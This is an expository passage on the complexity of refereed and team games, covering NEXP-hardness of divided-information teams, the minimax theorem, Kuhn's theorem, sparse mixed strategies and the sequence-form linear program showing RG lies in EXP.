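The standard short team game uses a dependency quantified Boolean formula. Such a formula specifies which of the "for every" variables each "there is" variable may depend on, instead of letting it depend on everything before it. For example:

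∀x₁ ∀x₂ ∃y₁(x₁) ∃y₂(x₂) : y₁ and y₂ differ exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both true.

The no-prover sets x₁ and x₂. One yes-prover sees only x₁ and sets y₁, and the other sees only x₂ and sets y₂. A single yes-prover who saw both variables could always win, but the team can't guarantee a win. When x₁ is false, y₁ and y₂ must be equal for both values of x₂, so y₂ can't change with x₂. When x₁ is true, y₂ must equal y₁ for one value of x₂ and differ from it for the other. Since y₁ doesn't depend on x₂, y₂ must change with x₂. The prover who sets y₂ can't satisfy both requirements because it doesn't see x₁.

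The PSPACE algorithm fails on this formula because it has to put all the moves in a single order, and whichever yes-prover comes second could then react to what the first one saw. If one yes-prover sees everything the other sees, a single order works and the problem stays in PSPACE.

Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, explain why these formulas can be solved in NEXP. If x₁ and x₂ are each a block of n variables, each yes-prover's strategy is a table with 2ⁿ entries. A nondeterministic machine can guess both tables and check them against every choice by the no-prover, all in exponential time.

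A game that Li and colleagues describe shows why such problems can be so hard. The no-prover picks two points on a graph, possibly the same point twice, and shows one to each yes-prover. Each yes-prover then names one of three colours. To win, they must name the same colour if they saw the same point, and different colours if an edge joins their points. A single yes-prover who saw both points could win on any graph. With two yes-provers, neither knows which point the other saw, so they can be sure of winning only if the whole graph has a valid three-colouring that both can follow.

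A small circuit can describe a graph with 2ⁿ points, each named by n bits. The game therefore takes only a few short messages, but a sure win requires a consistent colouring of exponentially many points. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is NEXP-complete. Peterson, Reif and Azhar (2001), in *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information*, proved that deciding the truth of dependency quantified formulas is also NEXP-complete.

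This result conflicts with a theorem in Reif and Peterson's 1981 report, which states that a small amount of memory is enough to decide any team game with a time limit. *Decision algorithms for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* (Peterson, Reif and Azhar, 2002) repeats the claim, with a memory bound of T(n) for games of length T(n). For teams with divided information, the claim can hold only if PSPACE equals NEXP. The algorithm in the 1981 proof chooses a strategy for the team and then checks each line of play. The memory bound includes one line of play but omits the strategy, which may be exponentially long. With a single yes-prover, the algorithm can choose the strategy one move at a time as it searches, but with a divided team it has to keep the whole strategy table consistent.

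Without a time limit, team games can be even harder. If the team members can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees, Reif and Peterson's algorithm removes the hidden information one level at a time. Each level replaces positions with sets of positions, which adds another exponential to the running time. If the members can't be ranked, two yes-provers against one no-prover are enough to make the problem undecidable, even when the game itself has constant memory.

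In the proof, each yes-prover recites, symbol by symbol, the successive configurations of a computer program until it halts. The no-prover can secretly hold one yes-prover back by one configuration. The game then compares the two recitations to check that each configuration follows from the one before, which takes only constant memory. Neither yes-prover knows whether it is ahead or behind, so the team can guarantee a win only if the program halts. In *Constraint Logic*, Demaine and Hearn (2008) found and repaired flaws in Peterson and Reif's original 1979 proof. They also point out that TEAM-PEEK, one of the games in the 1979 paper, is decidable after all.

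### Pure strategies against chance

Li and colleagues analyzed games with chance in which the yes-prover must still follow a pure strategy. They asked whether the yes-prover can guarantee an average payoff of at least a given threshold. If a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, the average payoff is the probability of winning.

In the table, the first class in each cell is for games whose input lists the whole tree of positions. The second is for games of polynomial length whose input gives only compact rules, so the tree can be exponentially larger than the input. Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems of deciding whether there is an x such that, for every y, x and y meet some easily checked condition, where x and y have polynomial length. In NEXPᴺᴾ, x and y may be exponentially long. Each problem is complete for the class shown, except where that class is P, which is an upper bound.

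| Yes-prover | No chance, any no-prover | Chance, no-prover sees everything | Chance, no-prover has perfect recall | Chance, team of no-provers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees everything | P / PSPACE | P / PSPACE | NP / NEXP | Σ₂ᴾ / NEXPᴺᴾ |
| Has perfect recall | P / PSPACE | NP / NEXP | NP / NEXP | Σ₂ᴾ / NEXPᴺᴾ |
| Is a team | NP / NEXP | NP / NEXP | NP / NEXP | Σ₂ᴾ / NEXPᴺᴾ |

The first column covers games without chance, which give PSPACE for a single yes-prover and NEXP for a team. With chance, hiding information from either side is enough to reach NEXP, even with one player on each side.

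The proof for explicit trees uses the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target. For example, the numbers might be 3, 5 and 6 and the target 7. Chance picks one of the numbers, and the yes-prover sees it and decides whether to keep it. The no-prover sees nothing and chooses between two payoff rules. Under the first, the yes-prover receives three times the number if it kept the number and nothing otherwise. Under the second, it receives 14 minus what the first rule would give.

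If the numbers in the yes-prover's plan add up to T, its average payoff is T under the first rule and 14 − T under the second. It can guarantee 7 only if T is 7. No subset of 3, 5 and 6 adds up to 7, so the best guarantee is 6. Finding the best pure strategy therefore means solving the subset problem, which is NP-complete.

A yes-prover who may randomize can do better by tossing a coin to decide whether to keep only the 6 or to keep the 3 and the 5. Its average payoff is then 7 under both rules, although no subset adds up to 7. Li and colleagues report that for explicit trees the problem is again in P when both players may use mixed strategies and have perfect recall. The NEXP entries for single players with perfect recall therefore don't apply to refereed games, whose provers may randomize.

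Those entries also depend on tiny differences in value. In the proof for compact rules, the yes-prover claims to have a valid tiling of a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ grid. Chance picks one cell and the yes-prover places a tile there. The no-prover, who sees neither the cell nor the tile, tries to name two neighbouring tiles in the yes-prover's plan that don't match. The yes-prover can guarantee at least 1 − 2^(−2n−1) if a valid tiling exists, and at most 1 − 2^(−2n) if not. For n = 10, the bounds differ by less than one part in two million, so an exact threshold can separate them but the bounded-error rule can't.

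Private alternation has a similar problem, because a yes-prover with no sure win may still lose only rarely. Suppose the no-prover secretly picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and the yes-prover names a number and loses only if the two match. The yes-prover has no sure win, so a private alternating machine rejects. But a yes-prover who names a number at random wins 999 times in 1,000, so a referee who ran this game once would almost certainly accept.

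## Why the provers may need mixed strategies

The yes-prover in the game with 1,000 numbers has to name a number at random, because a no-prover who knew its choice in advance would win every time. Refereed games allow both provers to use such mixed strategies, which gives every game a definite value. But a general mixed strategy can be too long even for an exponential-time algorithm to write down.

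### Matching bits

The simplest game in which the provers need randomness is the one mentioned earlier, where each prover privately sends the referee a bit and the referee accepts if the bits match.

| | No-prover sends 0 | No-prover sends 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-prover sends 0 | accept | reject |
| Yes-prover sends 1 | reject | accept |

If the yes-prover always sends 0, a no-prover who knows this sends 1, and the referee never accepts. Always sending 1 fails in the same way. If the yes-prover tosses a fair coin instead, its bit matches the no-prover's half the time whatever the no-prover does, so the yes-prover is guaranteed an acceptance probability of 1/2. A biased coin that gives 0 with probability p guarantees only the smaller of p and 1 − p.

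When the provers can't randomize, the result depends on who commits first. If the yes-prover does, the no-prover can choose the opposite bit, so the maximum of the minimum acceptance probability is 0. If the no-prover does, the yes-prover can match its bit, so the minimum of the maximum is 1. Neither value describes the game well, because the provers send their bits in parallel, without seeing each other's. If both provers choose their bits with fair coins, the acceptance probability is 1/2 in either order.

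### The minimax theorem

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees this agreement for every finite table of payoffs if one player wants a high payoff, the other wants a low one, and both may use mixed strategies. The player who commits second doesn't need to randomize, because each of that player's plans has a definite average payoff against the first player's known mixed strategy, and a mixture of plans can't do better than the best plan in it.

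Every refereed game can be written as such a table. The referee's running time limits the number and length of the messages, so each prover has finitely many pure strategies. The table has a row for each of the yes-prover's pure strategies and a column for each of the no-prover's, and each cell holds the probability, over the referee's coins, that the referee accepts. The table also accounts for hidden information, because a pure strategy must give the same answer in any two situations that its prover cannot tell apart.

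One way to prove the theorem is to let the provers play the same game T times. Fortnow and colleagues describe a learning method for this setting, due to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. A no-prover using this method starts by giving all its plans equal weight and draws its plan for each game according to the weights. After each game, it reduces the weight of every plan, with larger reductions for plans that would have given the yes-prover a better chance. The yes-prover knows the current weights before each game and chooses its best plan against them. Freund and Schapire proved that the no-prover's average result is still at most ε worse than that of the best single strategy it could have chosen in hindsight, where ε = 3√(ln N / T) and N is the number of the no-prover's plans.

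Let a be the average acceptance probability over the T games. Two things follow:

- If the no-prover plays the average of its T mixed strategies, no plan of the yes-prover achieves more than a, because the yes-prover was already choosing its best reply each time.
- If the yes-prover picks one of its own T plans at random, the no-prover can't push the acceptance probability below a − ε, because of Freund and Schapire's guarantee.

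The no-prover can therefore commit first and concede at most a, and the yes-prover can commit first and secure at least a − ε. Committing first is never an advantage, so the values for the two orders differ by at most ε. Since ε shrinks to zero as T grows, the two values must be equal. In the matching game, where N is 2, ε is about 0.025 after 10,000 repetitions.

### The size of a strategy

A pure strategy is a table with an answer for every situation the prover can distinguish. If the referee sends one 10-bit question and expects a one-bit answer, the table has 1,024 entries. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such tables, or about 10³⁰⁸, and a general mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of them.

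With questions of n bits, the table has 2ⁿ entries and there are 2^(2ⁿ) different tables. In games of several rounds, the prover needs an entry for every possible record of its exchange with the referee. The whole exchange has polynomial length, so the table still has only exponentially many entries. A pure strategy is exponentially long, but Feigenbaum notes that a mixed strategy can be doubly exponential in size. An exponential-time algorithm for finding a game's value can write down a pure strategy but not a mixed strategy of that size.

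### Randomizing one answer at a time

A prover can also randomize each answer when the question arrives, instead of drawing a complete plan before the game. Game theorists call this a behaviour strategy. It specifies a probability distribution over answers for each situation, and the prover draws independently each time it has to answer.

In a one-round game, this is just as good. The prover answers only one question, so nobody can observe how that answer is correlated with the answers it would have given to other questions. In the example with 10-bit questions, the prover needs only 1,024 probabilities, one for each question.

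With more rounds, correlations between answers matter. Suppose the referee asks the yes-prover for a bit in each of two rounds and asks the no-prover to guess a bit. The referee accepts if the yes-prover's two bits are equal and differ from the guess. The yes-prover can win half the time with a mixed strategy that chooses the plans "0, then 0" and "1, then 1" with equal probability. In the corresponding behaviour strategy, the prover picks a bit by tossing a coin in the first round and repeats it in the second, which it can do because it remembers its first answer.

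Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this is always possible for a player with perfect recall. For any mixed strategy, there is a behaviour strategy that gives every course of play the same probability, whatever the opponent does. To construct it, let h be the record of everything the prover has seen and done so far. Let w(h) be the total probability, under the mixed strategy, of the plans that would have given the prover's answers in h to the questions in h. At h, the prover gives answer k with probability

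w(h followed by k) / w(h).

If w(h) is 0, the prover never reaches h and may answer anything. The product of these fractions along any course of play is the final w, because everything else cancels, and this is the probability that the mixed strategy would have given the same answers. In the two-bit example, w is 1/2 after a first answer of 0 and still 1/2 after a second 0, so the second answer repeats the first with probability 1.

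The construction fails for a prover who forgets. If the yes-prover can't remember its first bit, it must toss a separate coin for each bit, and these show 1 with probabilities p and q. It then wins with probability pq against a guess of 0 and (1 − p)(1 − q) against a guess of 1. At least one of these probabilities is at most 1/4. The prover could win half the time by choosing a complete plan at random before the game, so for a forgetful prover a mixed strategy can be strictly better than any behaviour strategy.

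If the provers have perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem lets them replace mixed strategies with behaviour strategies, which removes one of the two exponentials. A behaviour strategy needs one probability for each answer in each situation, or exponentially many numbers. This makes it possible to solve the game in exponential time by linear programming.

### Mixing only a few plans

Another way to shorten a mixed strategy is to use only a few of the available plans. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that a player can come within ε of the best guarantee by choosing uniformly from a list of k plans, where

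k ≥ ln(c) / (2ε²)

and c is the number of pure strategies available to the opponent. The list may contain the same plan more than once. Payoffs here are between 0 and 1, as acceptance probabilities are.

The proof draws k plans at random from an optimal mixed strategy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that their average result against any one plan of the opponent falls short of its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²). If k is slightly larger than the bound on k above, this chance is less than 1/c. The opponent has only c plans, so the expected number that cause such a shortfall is less than 1. Therefore, some list of k plans has no such shortfall against any of the opponent's plans.

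Ingo Althöfer independently found the theorem in a form that applies to every mixed strategy, not only optimal ones. The random draw proves only that a good list exists, but *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) gives an algorithm that finds one without randomness.

#### Games with one turn

The bound is most useful when the referee asks nothing and each prover sends one message. Suppose the messages are 100 bits long, so c = 2¹⁰⁰ and ln(c) is about 69.3. Taking ε = 1/6 is enough to distinguish a value of at least 2/3 from one of at most 1/3, and the bound then gives a list of 1,248 messages.

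A prover can send the whole list as a single longer message. The referee then tries every pair of messages, one from each list, about 1.6 million pairs, and accepts if more than half of them lead to acceptance. If the original value was at least 2/3, the yes-prover has a fixed list that wins against every list the no-prover could send. If it was at most 1/3, the no-prover has such a list, so in either case neither prover needs to randomize any more.

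Fortnow and colleagues used this construction to show that approximating the value of such games is in the version of the class S₂ᴾ for problems with a promised gap. In S₂ᴾ, one of the two provers always has a single message that wins whatever the other sends. Ghosh and Watrous (2020), in *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games*, report that the class of bounded-error games with one turn, RG(1), equals S₂ᴾ, even if the referee may toss coins. S₂ᴾ lies inside ZPPᴺᴾ, the class of problems that a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can solve without error in expected polynomial time. Ghosh and Watrous also warn that Feige and Kilian used the name RG(1) for games with one full round, which decide PSPACE.

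The construction depends on the gap between 1/3 and 2/3. In the exact model, the referee may have to distinguish 1/2 from 1/2 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound gives a list of more than 10⁶¹ messages, although only about 10³⁰ different messages exist. Short lists therefore don't conflict with the theorem that one-turn games with an exact threshold decide everything in EXP.

#### How short the list can be

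Kalyanaraman and Umans (2007), in *Algorithms for Playing Games with Limited Randomness*, measure how many coins a player needs by the number of plans the player chooses among. Choosing among m plans takes at least log₂ m tosses, so a list of 1,248 messages needs 11, while a uniform choice among all 100-bit messages needs 100. They also note that the number of plans can't, in general, be smaller than the logarithm of the number of strategies.

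To illustrate the limit, suppose the yes-prover names a number from 1 to 100, the no-prover sends a list of 50 numbers, and the referee accepts if the yes-prover's number is not on the list. The value of this game is 1/2. The no-prover has about 10²⁹ possible lists, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 96. If the yes-prover randomizes over 50 numbers or fewer, the no-prover can list them all and always win. To guarantee even a 1/3 chance of acceptance, the yes-prover must randomize over at least 75 numbers.

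#### Longer games

Once the referee asks questions, a plan is a table that gives an answer to each possible question, and the number of possible tables is doubly exponential in the question length. In the game with 10-bit questions and one-bit answers, the opponent has c = 2¹⁰²⁴ plans, and the bound for ε = 1/6 gives a list of 12,777 plans of 1,024 bits each. For n-bit questions, both the number of plans in the list and the length of each plan are exponential in n. The provers can't send such lists to a polynomial-time referee, so the method that removes randomness from one-turn games doesn't work here.

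The bound still reduces a general mixed strategy from doubly exponential to exponential size. Unlike Kuhn's theorem, it doesn't require perfect recall, because the proof treats each plan as a single row of a table and doesn't depend on how the prover carries it out. Lipton and Young note that their theorem can be used in game characterizations of NEXP, where a machine has to guess and check a strategy. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) list an earlier paper by Ilan Newman among their tools, and Fortnow and colleagues credit Newman with the same sampling theorem.

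If approximation is not good enough, a prover can shorten its strategy without changing its behaviour. Koller and Megiddo (1996), in *Finding mixed strategies with small supports in extensive form games*, proved that every mixed strategy has an exact equivalent that uses no more plans than the size of the game tree. They work with the weights w(h), which determine everything an opponent or referee could observe.

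For example, suppose a behaviour strategy in the one-round game with 10-bit questions answers 1 to question i with probability pᵢ. The prover draws one random number u between 0 and 1 before the game and answers 1 to question i exactly when u is less than pᵢ, which happens with probability pᵢ. The 1,024 numbers pᵢ divide the range from 0 to 1 into at most 1,025 intervals, and all values of u in the same interval give the same table of answers. So the prover mixes at most 1,025 of the about 10³⁰⁸ possible plans.

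Koller and Megiddo showed that a computer can always convert a behaviour strategy this way in time polynomial in the size of the tree. For a player with imperfect recall, finding a short equivalent from the weights alone is NP-hard.

### Definitions with pure strategies

A definition of refereed games could instead require fixed plans. The yes-prover would commit to a plan, the no-prover would reply knowing that plan, and the input would count as a yes if the referee still accepted with high enough probability. Li and colleagues' results on pure strategies show that such games can be much harder to solve.

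Suppose the referee picks a random edge of a graph and then one of its two ends. It shows that end to the yes-prover, and shows the no-prover the whole edge without revealing which end it picked. Each prover names one of three colours, and the referee accepts if the colours differ.

A fixed plan for the yes-prover is a colouring of the graph. A no-prover who knows the colouring names the colour of either end of the edge. This matches the yes-prover's answer half the time if the ends have different colours, and every time if they have the same colour. The yes-prover's guarantee is therefore half the fraction of edges whose ends have different colours. The best guarantee is 1/2 if the graph has a valid three-colouring and less otherwise. With four points all joined to one another, at least one of the six edges has ends of the same colour, so the best guarantee is 5/12. Deciding whether a fixed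 plan can guarantee 1/2 is the same three-colouring problem that made the team game hard.

A yes-prover who may randomize can name a random colour and win with probability 2/3 on every graph. The no-prover can hold it to 2/3 by doing the same, so the value of the game is 2/3 whether or not the graph can be coloured. The difficulty came entirely from making the yes-prover commit to a plan that its opponent knew.

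This difference can also change the power of a bounded-error referee. In *Alternation in Interaction*, Kiwi, Lund and colleagues (1995) studied one-round games in which the yes-prover chooses its strategy before the no-prover does, and found that these games recognize the languages in NEXP. With mixed strategies, the order doesn't matter, and one-round games with bounded error recognize only the languages in PSPACE.

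A definition based on the yes-prover's fixed plans also treats the two sides differently. Neither prover has a winning bit in the matching game, so this definition would count the input as a no, while one based on the no-prover's fixed plans would count it as a yes. One could avoid the conflict by allowing only referees whose games always give one prover a winning plan. This restriction does not reduce the power of one-turn games with bounded error, as the lists of messages show, but it rules out the matching game and many others.

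Feigenbaum calls mixed strategies "essential" to the framework of the 1995 paper, and reports that its introduction explains why earlier attempts to characterize complexity classes by imperfect-information games with pure strategies were unsatisfactory. Mixed strategies are needed to define the value of an arbitrary game. Both acceptance rules compare that value with a threshold, and without mixed strategies the matching game would have no single value.

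Some protocols don't require the honest prover to toss coins. In an open game it can always play a fixed best move, and in the protocol that reaches EXP with many private rounds it also follows a fixed plan. These protocols are easier to analyze because a best reply to a fixed plan needs no randomness, so a proof that no deterministic liar can beat the honest prover also covers liars who randomize.

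Some games require an honest player to randomize. Fortnow and colleagues build one to show that computing the exact value of a game is hard. To argue that a given circuit outputs 1, one player names a single wire and the value it carries. If the circuit does output 1, this player can avoid an expected loss by picking the wire uniformly at random and naming its true value. If the player always picked the same wire, an opponent who knew which one could make it lose even though it told the truth.

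## Solving the game in exponential time by linear programming

An exponential-time algorithm can write down a behaviour strategy, which consists of exponentially many probabilities. To find the value of a game, the algorithm must also find the best strategy among infinitely many, which it can do by linear programming. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, and Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that a computer can solve one in polynomial time. Every refereed game whose provers have perfect recall translates into a linear program of exponential size, so RG lies inside EXP.

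### Game trees and information sets

As in an open game, the possible lines of play form a tree, with a node for each position and the starting position at the root. Feigenbaum treats the referee's coin tosses as chance moves. An information set is a group of nodes that look the same to the prover who moves there, so the prover must choose its moves with the same probabilities at all of them.

Take a game about a hidden coin. The referee tosses a fair coin and shows the result only to the yes-prover, who either stops or claims that the coin shows heads. After a claim, the referee tells the no-prover about it, and the no-prover either believes or doubts it. The referee then accepts with these probabilities:

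| Coin | Yes-prover stops | Claim, no-prover believes | Claim, no-prover doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Tails | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

A false claim helps the yes-prover if the no-prover believes it, and otherwise ruins the yes-prover's chances of winning. The yes-prover sees the coin, so it has two information sets, one for heads and one for tails. The no-prover hears the claim but doesn't see the coin, so its two nodes form a single information set.

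A referee questions both provers in parallel, but in a game tree only one player moves at a time. To represent parallel questioning, the yes-prover's answer can come first in the tree, with all the nodes that follow it in one information set of the no-prover. The no-prover then has to answer without knowing what the yes-prover said.

### Why the table of plans is too large

The yes-prover has four plans in the coin game, and the no-prover has two. The acceptance probabilities, averaged over the coin, are:

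| Yes-prover's plan | No-prover believes | No-prover doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Claim only on heads | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| Claim only on tails | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| Always claim | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The most the yes-prover can guarantee with a fixed plan is 1/2. The no-prover can hold the yes-prover to at most 5/8 by always doubting, so the value of the game is between 1/2 and 5/8.

A linear program with one unknown for each plan could find the value, but the number of plans grows much faster than the game tree. Suppose the referee draws one of 100 cards instead of tossing a coin, and the rest of the game has the same shape. The tree has 501 nodes, but the yes-prover has 2¹⁰⁰ plans, because a plan specifies one of two moves for each card.

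In *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, von Stengel (1999) calls information sets like these parallel, because the player's own earlier moves don't distinguish them. They typically arise when a player learns something about another player's move. One can shorten the table a little by merging plans that differ only in situations the player's own earlier moves rule out, but this doesn't help with parallel sets. Even after merging, the test games in *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, by von Stengel, Antoon van den Elzen and Dolf Talman, have about 2^√N plans for a tree with N nodes, which is again about 2¹⁰⁰ when N is 10,000.

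The table of plans for a refereed game can be doubly exponential in size, so an exponential-time algorithm has to work from the game tree without writing out the table.

### One number for each sequence of answers

Behaviour strategies avoid the table, but the acceptance probability is not linear in their probabilities. If a prover gives three answers in a row with probabilities a, b and c, the probability of the whole sequence is abc, and a linear program can't contain products of unknowns.

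Koller and Megiddo avoided this problem in *The Complexity of Two-Person Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (1992) by making the product itself the unknown. These products are the weights w(h) from the proof of Kuhn's theorem, called realization weights in this setting. A prover has one for each sequence of its own moves, including the empty sequence at the start of the game.

In the coin game, the yes-prover's weights must be at least 0 and satisfy three equations:

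- x(start) = 1
- x(heads, stop) + x(heads, claim) = x(start)
- x(tails, stop) + x(tails, claim) = x(start)

The weights on heads add up to 1, although heads comes up only half the time, because the weights record only the prover's own choices. Each information set gives one equation, in which the weight of the sequence leading to the set equals the sum of the weights after each possible answer. If x(tails, claim) were 1/3 and the referee then asked the yes-prover a second question, the weights after the possible second answers would have to add up to 1/3.

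Any weights that satisfy the equations come from a strategy, because dividing each weight by the one before it gives the prover's probabilities, as in Kuhn's construction. The equations therefore describe exactly the set of the prover's strategies.

In matrix notation, the equations are Ex = e for the yes-prover and Fy = f for the no-prover. E and F contain only 1, −1 and 0. Each matrix has one row for the start and one for each information set. The vectors e and f are each a 1 followed by zeros.

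The probability of reaching a given leaf is the product of the yes-prover's weight, the no-prover's weight and the probability of the chance moves on the way. Let A be a matrix with a row for each of the yes-prover's sequences and a column for each of the no-prover's. Each entry is the sum, over the leaves that its two sequences lead to, of the chance probability times the referee's probability of accepting. The game's acceptance probability is then xᵀAy, where x and y are the vectors of the yes-prover's and no-prover's weights.

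For the coin game, leaving out the yes-prover's empty sequence, whose row is all zeros, A is:

| | No answer | Believe | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, stop | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads, claim | 0 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Tails, stop | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, claim | 0 | 3/8 | 0 |

Each entry is half the corresponding acceptance probability because of the coin toss. In this tiny game the table is no smaller than the table of plans, but in the game with 100 cards the yes-prover has only 201 sequences, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ plans. A player never has more sequences than the tree has nodes.

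### Combining both provers in one program

The expression xᵀAy still multiplies the unknowns of one prover by those of the other. If x is fixed, however, the expression is linear in y, so finding the no-prover's best reply is a linear program:

minimize xᵀAy, subject to Fy = f and y ≥ 0.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program built from the same numbers. The dual of a minimization is a maximization, and the two have the same optimal value whenever both have solutions. The dual of the best-reply program is

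maximize fᵀv, subject to Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx.

The yes-prover wants to choose x so that this value is as large as possible. Both steps are now maximizations, so x can become an unknown again:

maximize fᵀv over x and v, subject to Ex = e, x ≥ 0 and Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx.

This program is linear in its unknowns, and its optimum is the value of the game. The vector v has one entry for the start and one for each of the no-prover's information sets. Each entry gives the part of the acceptance probability that the yes-prover can secure from that point on.

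In the coin game, let v₀ be the entry for the start and v₁ the entry for the information set after a claim. The program maximizes v₀ subject to the yes-prover's three equations and

- v₀ − v₁ ≤ (3/8)·x(heads, stop) + (1/8)·x(tails, stop)
- v₁ ≤ (3/8)·x(heads, claim) + (3/8)·x(tails, claim)
- v₁ ≤ (1/2)·x(heads, claim)

The first inequality limits the total to what the yes-prover secures after a claim plus what it gets by stopping. The other two limit v₁ to what the yes-prover gets if the no-prover believes and what it gets if the no-prover doubts. Both limits apply because the no-prover will pick the answer that is worse for the yes-prover.

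The best solution is to always claim on heads and to claim on tails with probability 1/3. Both limits on v₁ are then 1/2. Stopping on tails adds (1/8) × (2/3) = 1/12, so v₀ is 7/12.

The no-prover can also hold the yes-prover to 7/12 by doubting each claim with probability 2/3. On heads, the yes-prover then does best to claim, and the referee accepts with probability (1/3) × (3/4) + 2/3 = 11/12. On tails, the referee accepts with probability 1/4 whether the yes-prover stops or claims. The average is 7/12. Since the yes-prover can guarantee 7/12 and the no-prover can prevent anything higher, the value of the game is 7/12.

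The no-prover's strategy is the solution of the dual of the final program, and standard solvers compute both solutions together. The two programs have equal optimal values, which gives another proof of the minimax theorem. Von Stengel reports that von Neumann and George Dantzig noticed this connection in the late 1940s, when linear programming was being developed.

Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel published the program in *Fast Algorithms for Finding Randomized Strategies in Game Trees* (1994). Together, E, F and A are called the sequence form of the game. The program has one unknown for each of the yes-prover's sequences and one for each entry of v, and A has at most one non-zero entry for each leaf, so the program's size is proportional to the size of the tree.

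### The 1992 algorithm and a forgotten predecessor

Koller and Megiddo's original algorithm used realization weights for only one of the players. For the opponent it still considered complete plans, with one inequality for each:

v ≤ the acceptance probability when the yes-prover uses x and the no-prover uses this plan.

The resulting number of inequalities is exponential in the size of the tree, but Khachiyan's ellipsoid method doesn't have to list them. It starts with a region that contains the solution and tests the point at its centre. If the point violates an inequality, the method uses that inequality to cut away part of the region, then repeats with a smaller region. It needs only a way to find a violated inequality when there is one.

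For a proposed x and v, the algorithm finds the no-prover's best reply by working back from the leaves. It multiplies the acceptance probability at each leaf by the yes-prover's weight and the probability of the chance moves. At each of the no-prover's information sets, it adds up the results for each answer over all the nodes in the set and keeps the answer with the lowest total. If the resulting plan holds the acceptance probability below v, then x and v violate that plan's inequality. Otherwise they satisfy every plan's inequality, because no other plan gives a lower acceptance probability. The 1994 program removed the no-prover's plans, so that ordinary solvers could handle it.

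The main idea was more than thirty years old by then. Romanovsky (1962) had published an equivalent result in a three-page note in Russian, *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*. Elena Yanovskaya weakened its assumption of perfect recall in 1970. Von Stengel reports that English-speaking researchers overlooked both papers until shortly before 1999. Reinhard Selten had also described strategies by sequences in 1988, but not to compute them.

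### From the tree to EXP

For a refereed game, the algorithm must first build the linear program from the referee's code. Suppose that on inputs of length n the referee tosses m coins and reads a total of a bits from the provers. Since the referee runs in polynomial time, both numbers are at most p(n) for some polynomial p. The provers can pad their answers to a fixed length, so there are 2ᵃ possible lists of answers.

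The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. It runs the referee on every combination of coin string and list of answers, which takes 2^(m + a) runs of polynomial length.
2. In each run, it writes down what each prover has seen and done before each answer. Positions with the same record form one information set.
3. For each pair of complete records, one for each prover, it counts the coin strings that produce exactly those questions and lead to acceptance. It divides the count by 2ᵐ and enters the result in A.
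4. It writes down E and F, solves the linear program and compares the optimum with the threshold.

Perfect recall holds because each record contains all of the prover's earlier questions and answers. With 20 coins and 30 bits of answers, there are 2⁵⁰ runs, or about 10¹⁵. In general, the tree's size is at most exponential in the number of bits the referee uses and the number of rounds, as Gutoski states in *Entropy, Convex Optimization, and Competitive Quantum Interactions*.

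A solver that takes time Nᵏ on a linear program of size N takes time 2^(k·q(n)) on one of size 2^q(n). If q is a polynomial, so is k·q, and the whole procedure runs in exponential time, which proves that RG is contained in EXP.

The proof covers both acceptance rules. All the numbers in the linear program are fractions with denominators of at most m + 1 bits, so its optimum is also a fraction. The number of digits in the optimum is at most polynomial in the size of the program, so the solver can compute it exactly. The algorithm then checks whether the optimum is at least 1/2 under the exact rule, while a rough estimate is enough under the bounded-error rule.

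The exponential time bound depends on the limit on the game's length. A game with exponentially many moves can have a doubly exponential tree, and Reif's results on private alternation show that some games of that length require doubly exponential time. The method also depends on letting the yes-prover randomize. If the yes-prover had to use a fixed plan, every weight would be 0 or 1, and the linear program would become an integer program, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

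Unlike the depth-first search for open games, the algorithm has to store an exponentially large linear program. An algorithm that solved every refereed game in polynomial memory would prove that PSPACE equals EXP, because private questioning over many rounds can decide every problem in EXP. The upper bound also holds if the messages are quantum. *Toward a General Theory of Quantum Games* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2008) proves this using semidefinite programming, a generalization of linear programming.

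### Solving large games in practice

Researchers have used the sequence form to compute strategies for poker. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, mention simplified versions with about ten million positions, and Rhode Island Hold'em, a small variant designed for research. For much larger games, even a linear program whose size is proportional to the game's is too big, and researchers use counterfactual regret minimization. The computer plays the game against itself many times. At each information set, it keeps a running total for each answer of how much better that answer would have done than the strategy it used. It then chooses among the answers with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. Averaging the realization weights of all the strategies it has used gives a strategy that approaches an optimal one. Michael Bowling and colleagues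 used this approach in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015) on a two-player form of poker with more than 10¹³ information sets.

Regret minimization gives a second proof of the upper bound for bounded error. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T repetitions, and polynomially many repetitions in the size of the tree bring it below 1/6. The method is less suited to the exact rule, because the value may be so close to 1/2 that exponentially many repetitions would not distinguish the two.

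### What goes wrong when a prover forgets

In the linear program, the right-hand side of the equation for each information set is the weight of the one sequence of answers that leads there. If a prover forgets its own answers, several sequences may lead to the same information set, so no single weight can be used.

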